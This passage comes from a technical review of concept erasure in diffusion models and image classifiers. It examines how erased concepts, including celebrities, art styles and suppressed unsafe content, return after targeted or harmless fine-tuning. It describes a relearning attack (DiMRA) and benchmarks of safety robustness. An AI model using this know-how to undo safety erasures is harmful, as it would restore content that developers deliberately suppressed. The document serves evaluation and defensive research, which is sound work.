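Here $M_u$ is the unlearned model, $M_s$ is a model trained from scratch without the forgotten class, and $rt$ is the number of training steps a model needs to come within $\alpha$ per cent of the original model's accuracy on that class. The suggested $\alpha$ is 5 to 10. This margin is used because some unlearned models regained most of their accuracy within a few steps but took very long to regain the rest. An index near 1 is ideal. A much lower value means that the unlearned model still holds information about the class. A much higher value means that unlearning changed the weights so drastically that the change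 may be detectable.

Their own results show how the index can mislead. Two image classifiers scored 211 and 212 because the control reached the target in a single pass, leaving a tiny denominator. A third classifier, trained on photographs of house numbers, got a perfect score of exactly 1 with one of their two unlearning methods, yet it still recognised the "forgotten" digit 89.73% of the time, more often than the original had. Most likely the unlearned classifier and its control both reached the target within the smallest unit the researchers counted.

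For image generators, a savings ratio can use the same idea with a detection rate as the target:

$$S(r) = \frac{N_{\text{erased}}(r)}{N_{\text{never}}(r)}$$

The erased model needs $N_{\text{erased}}(r)$ training steps to reach detection rate $r$, and the never-trained control needs $N_{\text{never}}(r)$. Ebbinghaus's savings correspond to $1 - S$.

In an invented example, the control needs 500 steps before a classifier finds golf balls in 80% of its pictures. If the erased model reaches that level in 50 steps, $S = 0.1$, and the 90% saving is hard to explain unless the model kept something of the concept. If it needs 450 steps, $S = 0.9$, and random variation between training runs could explain the difference.

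### What else changes the count

Because DreamBooth can also teach a model new subjects, evidence of memory has to come from how much faster an erased model learns the concept than a model that never knew it. Some of that difference may come from parts of the model that the developer didn't edit. Stable Diffusion's text encoder was trained separately, and most erasure methods leave it unchanged. A U-Net never trained on images of golf balls would still receive an embedding for "golf ball" close to those of other balls and sports equipment, so it would have less to learn. This advantage cancels out only if both models use the same encoder. Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses a different encoder from its predecessors, which is one reason it is an imperfect natural control for them.

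Related concepts also speed up learning. A model that can draw tennis balls, eggs and orange peel can already draw most of the features of a golf ball. The control must therefore have been trained on the same related objects as the erased model. If a developer filtered the control's training data too broadly, the control would learn golf balls more slowly, and the erased model would seem to have retained more than it did.

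The training pictures can also skew the test. Li and colleagues restored Van Gogh's style with pictures generated by the original model, which carry that model's knowledge into the test. The erased model may also learn these pictures more easily than the control does for a reason unrelated to Van Gogh, since it was derived from the model that generated them. Real photographs or paintings would avoid both problems.

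The comparison also depends on the training settings. A high learning rate can bring both the erased model and the comparison model to the target in a few steps, hiding a real difference in speed. Training for a fixed number of steps, as Liu and Zhang did, measures how much a model recovers rather than how fast. The target matters too, because an erased model might be far ahead at a detection rate of 20% but have no lead at 90%, much as Chundawat and colleagues' classifiers recovered quickly and then stalled. Publishing the full learning curves for both models, over several runs, would be safer than publishing one ratio.

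Damage to a model can also be mistaken for forgetting, because it can slow relearning. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) trained LoRAs on a few pictures of an erased concept and sorted the results into "short-term" forgetting, where the concept returned quickly, and "long-term" forgetting, where it returned slowly or hardly at all. EraseDiff fell into the long-term group. But one model erased with EraseDiff scored about 233 on FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, compared with 17 for the original model, and a model that damaged would probably be slow to learn anything. Training the LoRA lowered the score to 59, so it was repairing the model's general ability to generate pictures while teaching it the concept.

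### Image generators with a never-trained control

Hardly any studies of image generators include a never-trained control. The clearest example is *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025), which uses very small models that take no text prompt. These are variational autoencoders, which compress each picture into a short list of numbers and can turn new random numbers into new pictures. One model learned handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and then unlearned the digit 1, while the other learned faces from CelebA and then unlearned those labelled male.

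For each data set, Mandal and Gottwald also trained a control on only the pictures they wanted to keep. They then gave every model 50 training steps on 20 pictures of the missing class, generated 128 images, and compared the gains:

$$\text{relative recovery} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's gain after 50 steps}}{\text{control's gain after 50 steps}}$$

A model's gain is the change in the share of its generated images that show the missing class. The ratio divides the unlearned model's gain by the control's, so a value above 1 means the unlearned model recovered more than the control in the same number of steps. A savings ratio is read in the opposite direction.

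| Unlearning method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | not tested |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 0.315 | not tested |
| Feature unlearning | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| Never-trained control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every unlearned digit model relearned less than the control, while every unlearned face model relearned more. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the digit models had really forgotten, but that the face models still encoded what they seemed to have forgotten.

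The table gives only ratios, but each measurement used 128 images, so only one set of whole-number counts fits. The digit control must have gained 111 images showing a 1, while the unlearned models, excluding gradient ascent, gained between 29 and 35. The face control gained 70 male faces, and the unlearned models gained between 93 and 107.

These gains are too large to be a return to normal. The original face model drew male faces about 29% of the time, and after 50 steps the unlearned versions' share had risen by 73 to 84 percentage points. Ones make up about 11% of the MNIST test digits, and even the models that supposedly resisted relearning had gained at least 23 points. The experiment therefore measured how fast twenty pictures could come to dominate a small network's output, rather than how soon the network returned to its original share. Counting the steps needed to reach that share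 could well give a different result, at least for the digits.

The score of zero for gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the unwanted pictures, shouldn't count as success either. The method ruined the network, raising its FID from 20.7 to 612.

The result for faces is the more convincing of the two. Sampling error would rarely produce even the smallest gap, 93 images against 70, and all four methods differ from the control in the same direction. But each figure comes from a single run, and all four methods share one control, so an unusually slow control run would have skewed all four comparisons in the same way.

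Mandal and Gottwald also worked with a much larger diffusion transformer of 675 million weights, which they trained to draw Labradors when asked for golden retrievers. They didn't build a control for it because training one from scratch would have taken too much compute. They mention, without giving figures, that ESD was particularly resistant to relearning from a few pictures on this model. That is hard to reconcile with Liu and Zhang's ESD models, which relearned their erased objects, although the architecture and the retraining were different.

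### Classifiers that never saw the class

Studies of image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain, include controls more often. They show how well a network can perform on a class it was never trained on.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tried to restore a forgotten class without using any images. They froze every layer of the network except the last and fed that layer random feature vectors. They kept the layer's labels for vectors it confidently assigned to a known class, and gave the missing class's label to those it was least sure about. They then retrained the last layer on this artificial set.

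On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the control's accuracy on the missing class rose from zero to 46.7% on average, although it was not shown any examples of that class at any stage. Features that the network had learned for other classes were enough to distinguish the new one, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 80.19% to 72.57%.

To allow for this, Dehghani and colleagues score each model on both counts:

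$$RS = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r + R_f}, \qquad \Delta RS = RS - RS_{\text{control}}$$

$R_f$ is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and $R_r$ is 1 minus any drop in accuracy on the other classes. Only a positive $\Delta RS$ is evidence that a model kept something specific to the forgotten class.

By this standard, some methods clearly leave much of the erased knowledge in place. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, networks unlearned with a method called Bad Teacher recovered to 96.24%, while the control reached 32.72%. Networks unlearned with SalUn, which developers also use on diffusion models, recovered to 80.92% on CIFAR-10, far above the control, but only to 35.7% on CIFAR-100, below that dataset's control. The summary table still lists SalUn's $\Delta RS$ on CIFAR-100 as +0.08 because it reports the worst class, not the average.

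In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) examined the internal features directly. They froze each network and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the last internal layer, to see whether it could still identify the forgotten classes. The table shows the probe's accuracy on those classes, in per cent. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

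| | CIFAR-10, 1 class removed | CIFAR-10, 3 removed | CIFAR-100, 1 removed | CIFAR-100, 10 removed | Tiny ImageNet, 1 removed | Tiny ImageNet, 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02 | 94.00 | 75.00 | 75.90 | 60.80 | 66.08 |
| Never-trained control | 77.35 | 67.33 | 85.20 | 60.94 | 46.40 | 30.36 |
| Random labels | 92.49 | 90.25 | 79.00 | 72.08 | 58.00 | 57.82 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 89.63 | 77.80 | 72.66 | 55.60 | 56.52 |
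| SCRUB | 74.79 | 78.23 | 72.40 | 66.92 | 56.00 | 56.90 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 73.91 | 67.20 | 62.32 | 58.00 | 54.68 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that a probe recovers nearly the original accuracy from networks that seem to have forgotten. For a single CIFAR-100 class, this is not evidence of memory, because the control does better than every unlearned network and the original. When several classes are removed, however, all four methods beat the control on all three datasets, by as much as 27 points on Tiny ImageNet. The control then has fewer classes similar to the missing ones to draw on, so the comparison shows what the unlearned networks kept.

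Erasing only golf balls from a text-to-image model seems closest to the single-class case, because the model can still generate thousands of other objects. A model never trained on the erased class would do best in this case, and researchers who don't run a control are most likely to mistake general skill for memory.

The two classifier studies agree on some methods and disagree on others. Both place SalUn above the control on CIFAR-10 and below it on CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-100, Dehghani and colleagues also found that random labels, SCRUB and NegGrad+ left networks easier to restore than the control, by 22 points or more on average, while all three fell below the control in Gao and colleagues' probe of a single class. The two tests measure different things. The probe is trained on labelled pictures of the missing class, so it finds any features that could separate that class, including ones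 that came from other classes. The test with random vectors uses no such pictures, and its result depends much more on how the network's last layer already divides up its features.

### Filtering and unlearning side by side

For large generative models, the nearest controlled comparison concerns language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the subject to these models and to models that had been trained on unfiltered text and given safeguards afterwards. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this training, more than ten times as much as the others.

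This result can be loosely read as a savings ratio below 0.1. It is the best evidence so far that a large model relearns a suppressed subject much faster than one never trained on that subject learns it.

The figure may not apply to image models. Knowledge of a technical field consists of many separate facts, and a model that lacks them has to learn most of them one by one, whereas a single photograph can show a whole golf ball. An image model never trained on golf balls might therefore learn them in so few steps that an erased model could hardly be faster. The ratio would then be near 1 even if the erasure had removed nothing, so the test can miss remaining knowledge of easy concepts. With harder concepts, such as a painter's style with its many habits of colour and brushwork, a difference in speed would probably be easier to detect.

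### Searching the erased model without retraining it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tests whether erased concepts can be recovered without changing the model's weights, using ten objects and three painting styles. One test, textual inversion, searches for an artificial word embedding that makes the model draw the concept. It brought the concept back in 71.2% of pictures after UCE, 65.9% after ESD-x and 31.8% after ESD-u. After STEREO, which repeatedly finds such inputs and trains against them, the rate was 6.3%.

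For UCE and ESD-x, this supports the usual reading of the relearning experiments. Since no weights changed, the models must have kept most of what they needed to draw the objects. An optimised embedding does carry some information of its own, but very little compared with what is needed to draw an entire object. A cruder probe can add even less. It adds extra noise at each denoising step, repeats the run several times and keeps the image closest to the concept. This still brought the concept back in 30.7% of images after ESD-x and 21.9% after UCE.

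Other probes give the model more help, and their results are harder to interpret. In one, the original model starts the picture and the erased model finishes it. When the original did the first 10 of 50 steps, the STEREO model completed a recognisable object or style in 21.2% of cases, although it had almost entirely withstood textual inversion. Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) used the same technique in *Unlearning or Concealment?* and found that an ESD-x model could finish Van Gogh's *Starry Night* after the original had done the first quarter of the steps. But the noisy picture may already contain the painting's layout by then, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the erased model. The same uncertainty arises when the original model makes the training pictures.

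Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, started from finished pictures. For each picture of an erased concept, they ran the denoising process backwards to find starting noise from which the erased model would reproduce it, and then asked how ordinary that noise was. Their measure is

$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}(E, \mathcal{N})}{\text{EMD}(R, \mathcal{N})}$$

where EMD (earth mover's distance) measures how far apart two distributions are. The numerator compares the likelihoods of the noise behind pictures of the erased concept, $E$, with those of ordinary random noise, $\mathcal{N}$, and the denominator does the same for unrelated pictures, $R$. A thorough erasure should give a large $d$. Across nine methods and six concepts the highest value was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many erased models scored about the same as the original.

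This shows that the erased models can still produce the pictures, but not that they remember them. The starting noise for one image contains 16,384 numbers, enough to hold much of that image, so a competent model might reproduce a parachute this way without ever having seen one. Rusanovsky and colleagues define memory broadly enough to include whatever a model can do by generalising. They compare the erased models with the original, but only a comparison with a model never trained on the concept could separate memory from generalisation.

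Some methods also fare differently under inversion and retraining. Rusanovsky and colleagues found suitable noise for every kind of erased model they tried, including AdvUnlearn, the one method that largely withstood Li and colleagues' LoRA training. CeFlune resisted most searches but not the LoRA.

Gradient ascent did well in both kinds of test because it damaged the model's ability to draw even unrelated concepts. Textual inversion recovered the erased concepts in only 0.6% of pictures, but a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.2%, compared with 75.0% after UCE.

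## Experiments in which erased concepts return after harmless fine-tuning

If golf balls are erased from a model and it starts drawing them again after fine-tuning on pictures without golf balls, it cannot have learned what they look like from those pictures. Harmless fine-tuning is therefore a better test of leftover knowledge than deliberate retraining, provided the training pictures don't contain the concept. It is also closer to what most users do.

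The effect also occurs in image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget chosen training examples, then fine-tuned them on only the examples they were meant to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100%.

### Seven erasure methods, four tasks

Suriyakumar and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) ran the widest test on image generators. Their four tasks were to remove 100 celebrities, Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and four kinds of unsafe content (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, EraseDiff, SDD (a relative of ESD) and SHS (which retrains the weights that matter most to the concept).

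They then fine-tuned each erased model for 1,000 steps on other concepts from the same domain. The celebrity set held 250 generated pictures of ten people who were not on the erased list. The object set was smaller, with five pictures each of things such as trout, bees, roses and lobsters. The table gives detection rates (%) for both tasks before and after fine-tuning.

| | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
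|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

After fine-tuning, the celebrity detector identified the right person in 95.0% of the ESD model's pictures, compared with more than 99% for the original model, so almost all of ESD's erasure was undone. EraseDiff had removed the objects almost completely, but fine-tuning brought nearly all of them back. MACE's erasure was more resistant, and UCE's results barely changed.

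The celebrity results are strong evidence that an erased model can retain concepts it seems to have lost. A model might generate a golf ball by drawing on similar objects, but portraits of ten people don't show what someone else looks like. The text encoder may supply a rough idea of a person's age or hair, but the detector has to recognize the specific person. Most of those 100 faces must still have been in the ESD model's weights.

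Some of the high rates reflect concepts that were never fully erased. SalUn's models drew the "erased" objects 83.1% of the time before any fine-tuning, so the later 91.3% is weak evidence of relearning. SDD had removed fewer than half of the celebrities. UCE's rate on unsafe content barely changed, from 64.9% to 67.0%, because the method had removed so little of it before fine-tuning.

The printed spread for SalUn's 83.1% is also odd. It is 53.1 points across three random seeds, which is too large for 83.1% to be the mean of three percentages. The figures are probably medians, in which case one SalUn run may have erased the objects much better than the others.

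Iron Man returned less often. EraseDiff's rate rose from 0% to 36.7%, while ESD's rose from 0% to only 10%. All the rates for this task are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 pictures per measurement, so ESD's rise may be only three pictures. MACE's rate on the objects fell slightly, although Suriyakumar and colleagues say MACE showed modest resurgence on all four tasks.

Part of the experiment was repeated on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ESD, SDD and UCE. The figure for erased celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9% with ESD but only from 0.2% to 0.4% with UCE, so the contrast between these two methods isn't limited to one version of the model.

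### What makes the return larger or smaller

Suriyakumar and colleagues identify the number of concepts erased together as one of the main influences on whether erased concepts return, and they list scaling to many concepts among the challenges for erasure. ESD's results fit this pattern, with detection rates after fine-tuning of 95.0% for 100 erased celebrities and 10% for a single erased comic-book hero, but the two tasks also differ in their detectors and training images. UCE shows no such trend. After full fine-tuning, its detection rates were 0.1%, 0.0% and 0.3% for models with 5, 10 and 100 celebrities erased.

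The replacement a developer chooses for an erased concept also affects how much the concept returns. With MACE, ships returned less when replaced with "ground" than with the vaguer "object", and celebrities returned more when replaced with "a female celebrity" or "a male celebrity" than with "a person". MACE also has a setting that keeps the edited weights close to the original ones. In models with ten erased celebrities, strengthening it beyond a certain point caused more than half of the pictures to show the erased person after fine-tuning. Changing the setting made no difference to how much ships returned.

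Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that erasures made through small weight changes are easy to undo, and that larger changes are harder to reverse. The celebrity results support this, but the ship results suggest that a well-chosen replacement for the erased concept can matter more than the size of the edit.

The amount of fine-tuning mattered little. Concepts erased with MACE still returned when the researchers shortened the training, and in one case 20 steps were enough. Training a LoRA (a small add-on file) caused about as much resurgence as training every weight, though full training was sometimes slightly worse.

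### Erased objects in pictures of something else

An erased concept can also appear when the prompt asks for a different one. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this incidental concept resurgence. In their example, MACE had removed cats, trucks, cars, ships and birds, but after harmless fine-tuning, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced a car.

Fine-tuning rarely caused erased objects to appear when the prompt named a different object. The test used 2,000 prompts for objects that the model was supposed to keep, and measured how often an erased object appeared after fine-tuning but not before. The highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 prompts, for SDD with five erased objects. MACE reached 0.3% with three erased objects and 0.4% with five. UCE, which was very stable in the main experiment, reached 0.37% with three. SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff had no such cases, even though their erased objects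 returned almost every time a prompt named them.

Some of these cases may be ordinary, since a picture of an airport can easily include a car, and the count isn't compared with how often the original model would have drawn one. But if the effect is real, a filter that blocks prompts containing the word "car" would miss the concept when it returns under the prompt "airplane".

### Golf balls after golf clubs

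In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tracked the return of an erased concept in stages. They erased golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on ten related concepts in turn: golf clubs, golf tees, driving ranges, miniature golf, tennis balls, baseball gloves, soccer balls, frisbees, yoga mats and piano keyboards. For each concept, they used 50 images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.

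Pictures of golf tees often include a ball, so the researchers gave the generator a negative prompt, which steers it away from a named thing, and used a classifier to remove any picture in which it found a golf ball. The classifier might still have missed balls a few pixels wide on a driving range, but not enough of them to make up a normal training set.

To say when a concept has come back, George and colleagues define a revival point. It is the smallest number of fine-tuning concepts after which the model passes two tests at once:

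- its CLIP score on prompts for the erased concept is no more than 0.02 below the original model's
- a classifier finds the concept in at least 30% of its pictures

A revival point of 4 means the model passed both tests after fine-tuning on four concepts, or 200 pictures. Zero means it passed before any fine-tuning, so the erasure had failed. A model that never passes both is marked "R", for resistant. Each detection rate in the table is a percentage of 100 pictures. The original model scored 98% on both golf balls and Van Gogh's style.

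| | Golf ball, before | Golf ball, after ten concepts | Revival point | Van Gogh, before | Van Gogh, after ten concepts | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0 | 54 | 4 | 8 | 44 | 5 |
| SalUn | 0 | 46 | 3 | 15 | 70 | 1 |
| EraseDiff | not given | not given | | 13 | 60 | 1 |
| MACE | 0 | 15 | R | not given | not given | |
| UCE | 1 | 11 | R | 31 | 53 | 0 |
| Receler | 0 | 4 | R | 0 | 13 | R |

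The golf ball came back in about half of the pictures from the ESD-u and SalUn models. Dogs returned more fully, with ESD's rate rising from 18% to 100%. Golf balls remained mostly absent from the UCE and Receler models' pictures. However, UCE had never properly removed Van Gogh's style, and fine-tuning on other styles such as Fauvism and Cubism strengthened what was left of it.

The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives two opposite orders for the ten concepts, and which one is right affects how alarming these results are. One passage orders them from least to most similar to the erased concept, and another from most to least similar. If golf clubs and tees came first, ESD-u's first 200 pictures were all golfing scenes, but if piano keyboards and yoga mats came first, much less related pictures were enough to bring the erased concept back.

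*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) later reused the protocol, fine-tuning first on the concepts nearest the erased one. Golf balls returned to an ESD-u model after only 50 pictures, and their detection rate peaked at 75%. With ESD-x, which edits only the cross-attention layers, they returned only after fine-tuning on four concepts, and the rate peaked at 55%. Van Gogh's style reached 71.4% with ESD-u but never rose above 19% with ESD-x.

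### Resistant models in which the concept still returned

*The Illusion of Unlearning* marks a model "R" (resistant) unless both its detection rate and its CLIP score reach their thresholds, so a model can keep the mark despite a large rise in detection. In one experiment on a sensitive category of content, Receler's detection rate rose from 0% to 61%, twice the threshold, but it was marked resistant because its CLIP score ended at 0.28, below the required level of about 0.30. MACE also got an "R" in that experiment, after its detection rate rose from 16% to 70%.

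CLIP compares the whole image with the whole prompt, so an image can contain the erased concept and still score poorly because the setting is wrong or the concept is badly drawn. Requiring both tests protects against false positives from the classifier, but a developer who wants to keep a concept out would care about the 61% regardless of the CLIP score.

George and colleagues describe the golf ball's return as evident in the supplement's image galleries, which include outputs from the MACE and UCE models, although both models are marked "R". Receler did well on golf balls (0% to 4%) and Van Gogh (0% to 13%), but its figure for dogs rose from 0% to 22%, which a developer might not call resistant.

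### Training on everything except the concept

*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses harmless pictures. The attacker has a model from which something has been erased, but doesn't know what. To bring it back, the attacker fine-tunes the model on a broad set of ordinary pictures with the usual noise-prediction loss. Yuan and colleagues call this the Diffusion Model Relearning Attack, or DiMRA. It counts as relearning because the attacker aims to recover what was erased, but an innocent user with a large collection of pictures would train the model in the same way.

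The first experiment used a small model trained on CIFAR-10, from which one class at a time had been erased. The model was then fine-tuned on real photographs of the other nine classes, taken from the part of CIFAR-10 it had never trained on. After 20,000 steps of SalUn erasure, none of the model's pictures counted as a cat, but during the harmless fine-tuning the share that did reached 69.1%. When airplanes were the erased class, they returned in only 4.2% of pictures. A method based on gradient ascent did worse, with cats returning in 92.0% of pictures.

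These figures are peaks over 60,000 training steps, so they show the strongest return of a concept rather than the level at which it settled. They are still useful because the fine-tuning used neither the original model nor any images of the erased class.

Yuan and colleagues tested Van Gogh's style on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been trained further on 50 artistic styles. They erased Van Gogh's style, then fine-tuned the model on the other 49. In models that had undergone 1,000 steps of erasure, the style's detection rate during fine-tuning peaked at 100% for ESD, EraseDiff and concept ablation (which trains the model to draw something more general in the concept's place). About 400 steps of fine-tuning were enough to reverse the erasure for those three methods. The detection rate peaked at 78% for SalUn and 60% for SHS.

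Longer erasure helped some methods greatly. After 5,000 steps of erasure, SalUn's peak fell to 9% and SHS's to 12%, and their image quality, measured by FID, improved slightly. ESD still peaked at 91%. Some of the fragility in other studies may therefore come from stopping erasure too early, at least for SalUn and SHS.

The original model generated the training pictures, which covered 49 styles. None were in Van Gogh's style, but they shared other features of that model's output, and training on them may have moved the erased model back towards the original. Yuan and colleagues assume, but did not test, that an attacker could get similar pictures from the erased model. A picture counted as a Van Gogh if his style was among the classifier's top three predictions. Yuan and colleagues left UCE out of the comparison because they class it as a filter on the prompt and designed DiMRA for methods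 that retrain the network. Their own erasure method, DiMUM, resisted relearning best in both experiments.

### A benchmark that uses everyday photographs

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, moved further from the erased concept. Their benchmark takes models whose developers have suppressed unsafe content and fine-tunes them on harmless data, in the main test about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. It scores safety, agreement with the prompt, picture quality, and robustness, meaning how well the safety survives. The robustness score is

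$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta_h}}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the change in the harmfulness score after fine-tuning. A model that doesn't change scores 0.5. Higher scores mean that it became safer and lower scores that it became less safe.

After full fine-tuning on everyday photographs, RECE, an extension of UCE, performed best of eleven methods with a score of 0.980, followed by UCE with 0.942. SalUn and EraseDiff both scored 0.726, ESD 0.684 and MACE 0.657. AdvUnlearn (0.159) and FMN (0.149) scored lowest. UCE also beat ESD on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. There is little other evidence about harmless fine-tuning on newer architectures.

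By Alam and colleagues' formula, a score above 0.5 means that a model became safer. Seven of the eleven scores are above 0.5, so the results don't support their description of a general collapse of safety. If harmfulness is a percentage, as the benchmark's safety score implies, AdvUnlearn's score of 0.159 corresponds to a rise in harmfulness of less than two percentage points.

The scores are also inconsistent with each other. SalUn's safety score implies that the classifiers flagged only 0.2% of its pictures before fine-tuning. Even if that share fell to zero, its robustness score could be no higher than 0.55, yet the benchmark lists it as 0.726, and as 1.000 after LoRA training. The benchmark is therefore usable for ranking methods, but much less so for measuring how much unsafe content returned.

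AdvUnlearn ranks near the bottom in SPQR after full fine-tuning and last after LoRA training, even though it was the only method that largely withstood Li and colleagues' attempt to restore Van Gogh with a LoRA. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different concepts and different amounts and kinds of data. But resisting a LoRA that targets one painter does not guarantee that a method will keep unsafe content erased after months of routine updates.

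The scores also depended on the type of fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi lowered UCE's average to 0.571 and ESD's to 0.291. Artistic and medical pictures lowered the scores of most of the weaker methods less. LoRA training reduced robustness less than full fine-tuning for six of the eleven methods and more for four, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues found little difference. Larger LoRAs reduced robustness more than smaller ones.

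Every model's FID improved after fine-tuning, and its CLIP score rose or stayed level, so a user would have had little reason to suspect that its safety had weakened. FID improved most in the models that erasure had damaged most, falling by 217 points for EraseDiff but by less than one for MACE. Harmless fine-tuning can thus repair a model's general image quality and weaken its safety in the same run. Repeating the original erasure afterwards recovered 86% of the earlier safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN.

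### How close the harmless pictures were

None of these data sets was meant to contain the erased concept, but most contained closely related images, such as portraits of other celebrities. The training captions also resembled the test prompts. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained on captions such as "A portrait of [name]" and tested with the same phrase and an erased name. For objects, they used "a photo of the [object]" in both training and testing. Some of the training may have restored a general link between such phrases and a clear picture of whatever the name refers to.

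Within a domain, resurgence was about the same whether the fine-tuning concepts came from the top, middle or bottom third by CLIP similarity to the erased ones. Closeness mattered much more across domains. When the celebrity-erased models were fine-tuned on pictures of objects, and the object-erased models on pictures from other domains, concepts returned far less often, particularly the celebrities. This agrees with the paper's theorem for a simplified linear model, in which resurgence depends on how much the new data overlap with the erased concept.

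On this evidence, fine-tuning a model on furniture is unlikely to bring back an erased celebrity but might well bring back an erased object. The risk is greatest for users who fine-tune in the same domain as the erased concept, such as a studio that trains a model on a dozen painters' styles after the developer has erased Van Gogh's.

The amount of training varies just as widely. George and colleagues used 500 pictures, close to the number in an ordinary hobby project. Yuan and colleagues used nearly 20,000 in their Van Gogh test, covering every style except the erased one, and trained for 60,000 steps in their CIFAR-10 experiments. A typical user is unlikely to train a model that much, but a company that keeps updating one might.

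### Why UCE survives harmless training but not targeted training

When UCE had removed a concept in the first place, the erasure held up well in nearly every experiment with harmless data. It held up much worse when the training data included the concept. In Liu and Zhang's tests, DreamBooth brought back many of the objects that UCE had erased, and a LoRA that Li and colleagues trained on Van Gogh's style undid most of what remained of UCE's erasure of that style.

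A small edit should be fragile under both kinds of training, so the small size of UCE's edit, which Liu and Zhang blame for its failures, can't explain this difference.

A better explanation lies in where the edit sits and what the captions say. UCE changes the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that an erased word retrieves the key and value of its replacement. Suppose a training caption contains a word with embedding $c$. One step of plain gradient descent changes such a matrix by $-\eta\,g\,c^T$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ the error signal at the matrix's output. For an erased word with embedding $e$, the output changes by

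$$\Delta W\,e = -\eta\,g\,(c^T e)$$

The factor $c^T e$ measures how much the two embeddings overlap. When the captions are about lobsters and roses, the overlap with "golf ball" is limited and the error signal is unrelated to golf balls, so the erased word may drift a little, but training doesn't push it back towards its old meaning. When the caption says "golf ball" and the picture shows one, $c$ equals $e$, the overlap is at its largest, and the error signal points towards golf balls. The U-Net's other layers, which UCE never changed, can still draw the ball once they receive the right signal for the word.

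ESD-u changes the layers outside cross-attention. Every picture passes through these layers, so training on any picture can alter them. Aladawi and colleagues give much the same reason why ESD-u is weaker than ESD-x.

Two results fit this account. When Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers of their UCE models, which include the matrices UCE had edited, no more than 0.4% of pictures showed an erased celebrity. UCE's erasure therefore held even when training updated the edited matrices. Van Gogh's style also did not return to the ESD-x model, whose edit is in the same layers. Golf balls, however, returned to an ESD-x model in up to 55% of pictures, so the location of the edit does not fully explain whether a concept returns. ESD-x gradually trains a word away from its old meaning, whereas UCE replaces the meaning outright, which may leave less for neighbouring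 words to restore.

The protection also depends on how well UCE erased the concept, which varies with the replacement and the set-up. George and colleagues mapped "golf ball" to "outdoor activity", which cut detection to 1%, and detection stayed low after harmless fine-tuning. Aladawi and colleagues' UCE model still drew golf balls 80% of the time before any fine-tuning. For Van Gogh's style, however, UCE erased less in George and colleagues' study. It left the style in 31% of pictures, and harmless fine-tuning raised that to 53%. In Aladawi and colleagues' study, the figure rose from 11% to a peak of 24%.

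Even a thorough UCE edit depends on users never fine-tuning the model on images of the erased concept captioned with the erased word. Someone who fine-tunes on holiday photographs, a few of them with "golf ball" in the caption, is unintentionally repeating the targeted experiment on a small scale. A developer who has published the weights can't see those captions or rule them out.

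## Mathematical explanations of why erased concepts return

Two papers offer general reasons why ordinary training restores erased concepts. Suriyakumar and colleagues study a diffusion model simple enough to analyse exactly, and conclude that a concept returns when the new training overlaps with it. Yuan and colleagues argue, without a theorem, that erasure never lets the weights settle, so later training moves them back to where they were. Both arguments have gaps, some of which change what a developer should expect.

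### A diffusion model with a single matrix

The simplified model replaces the whole neural network with one square matrix $W$. A picture is a list of $d$ numbers, $x_0$, and its noisy version is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. When $\alpha_t$ is near 1 the picture is almost clean, and when it is near 0 almost nothing but noise remains. The matrix predicts the noise as $Wx_t$, and training minimises the average squared error $\mathcal{L}_t(W) = \mathbb{E}\|Wx_t - \epsilon\|^2$. The model has no prompt.

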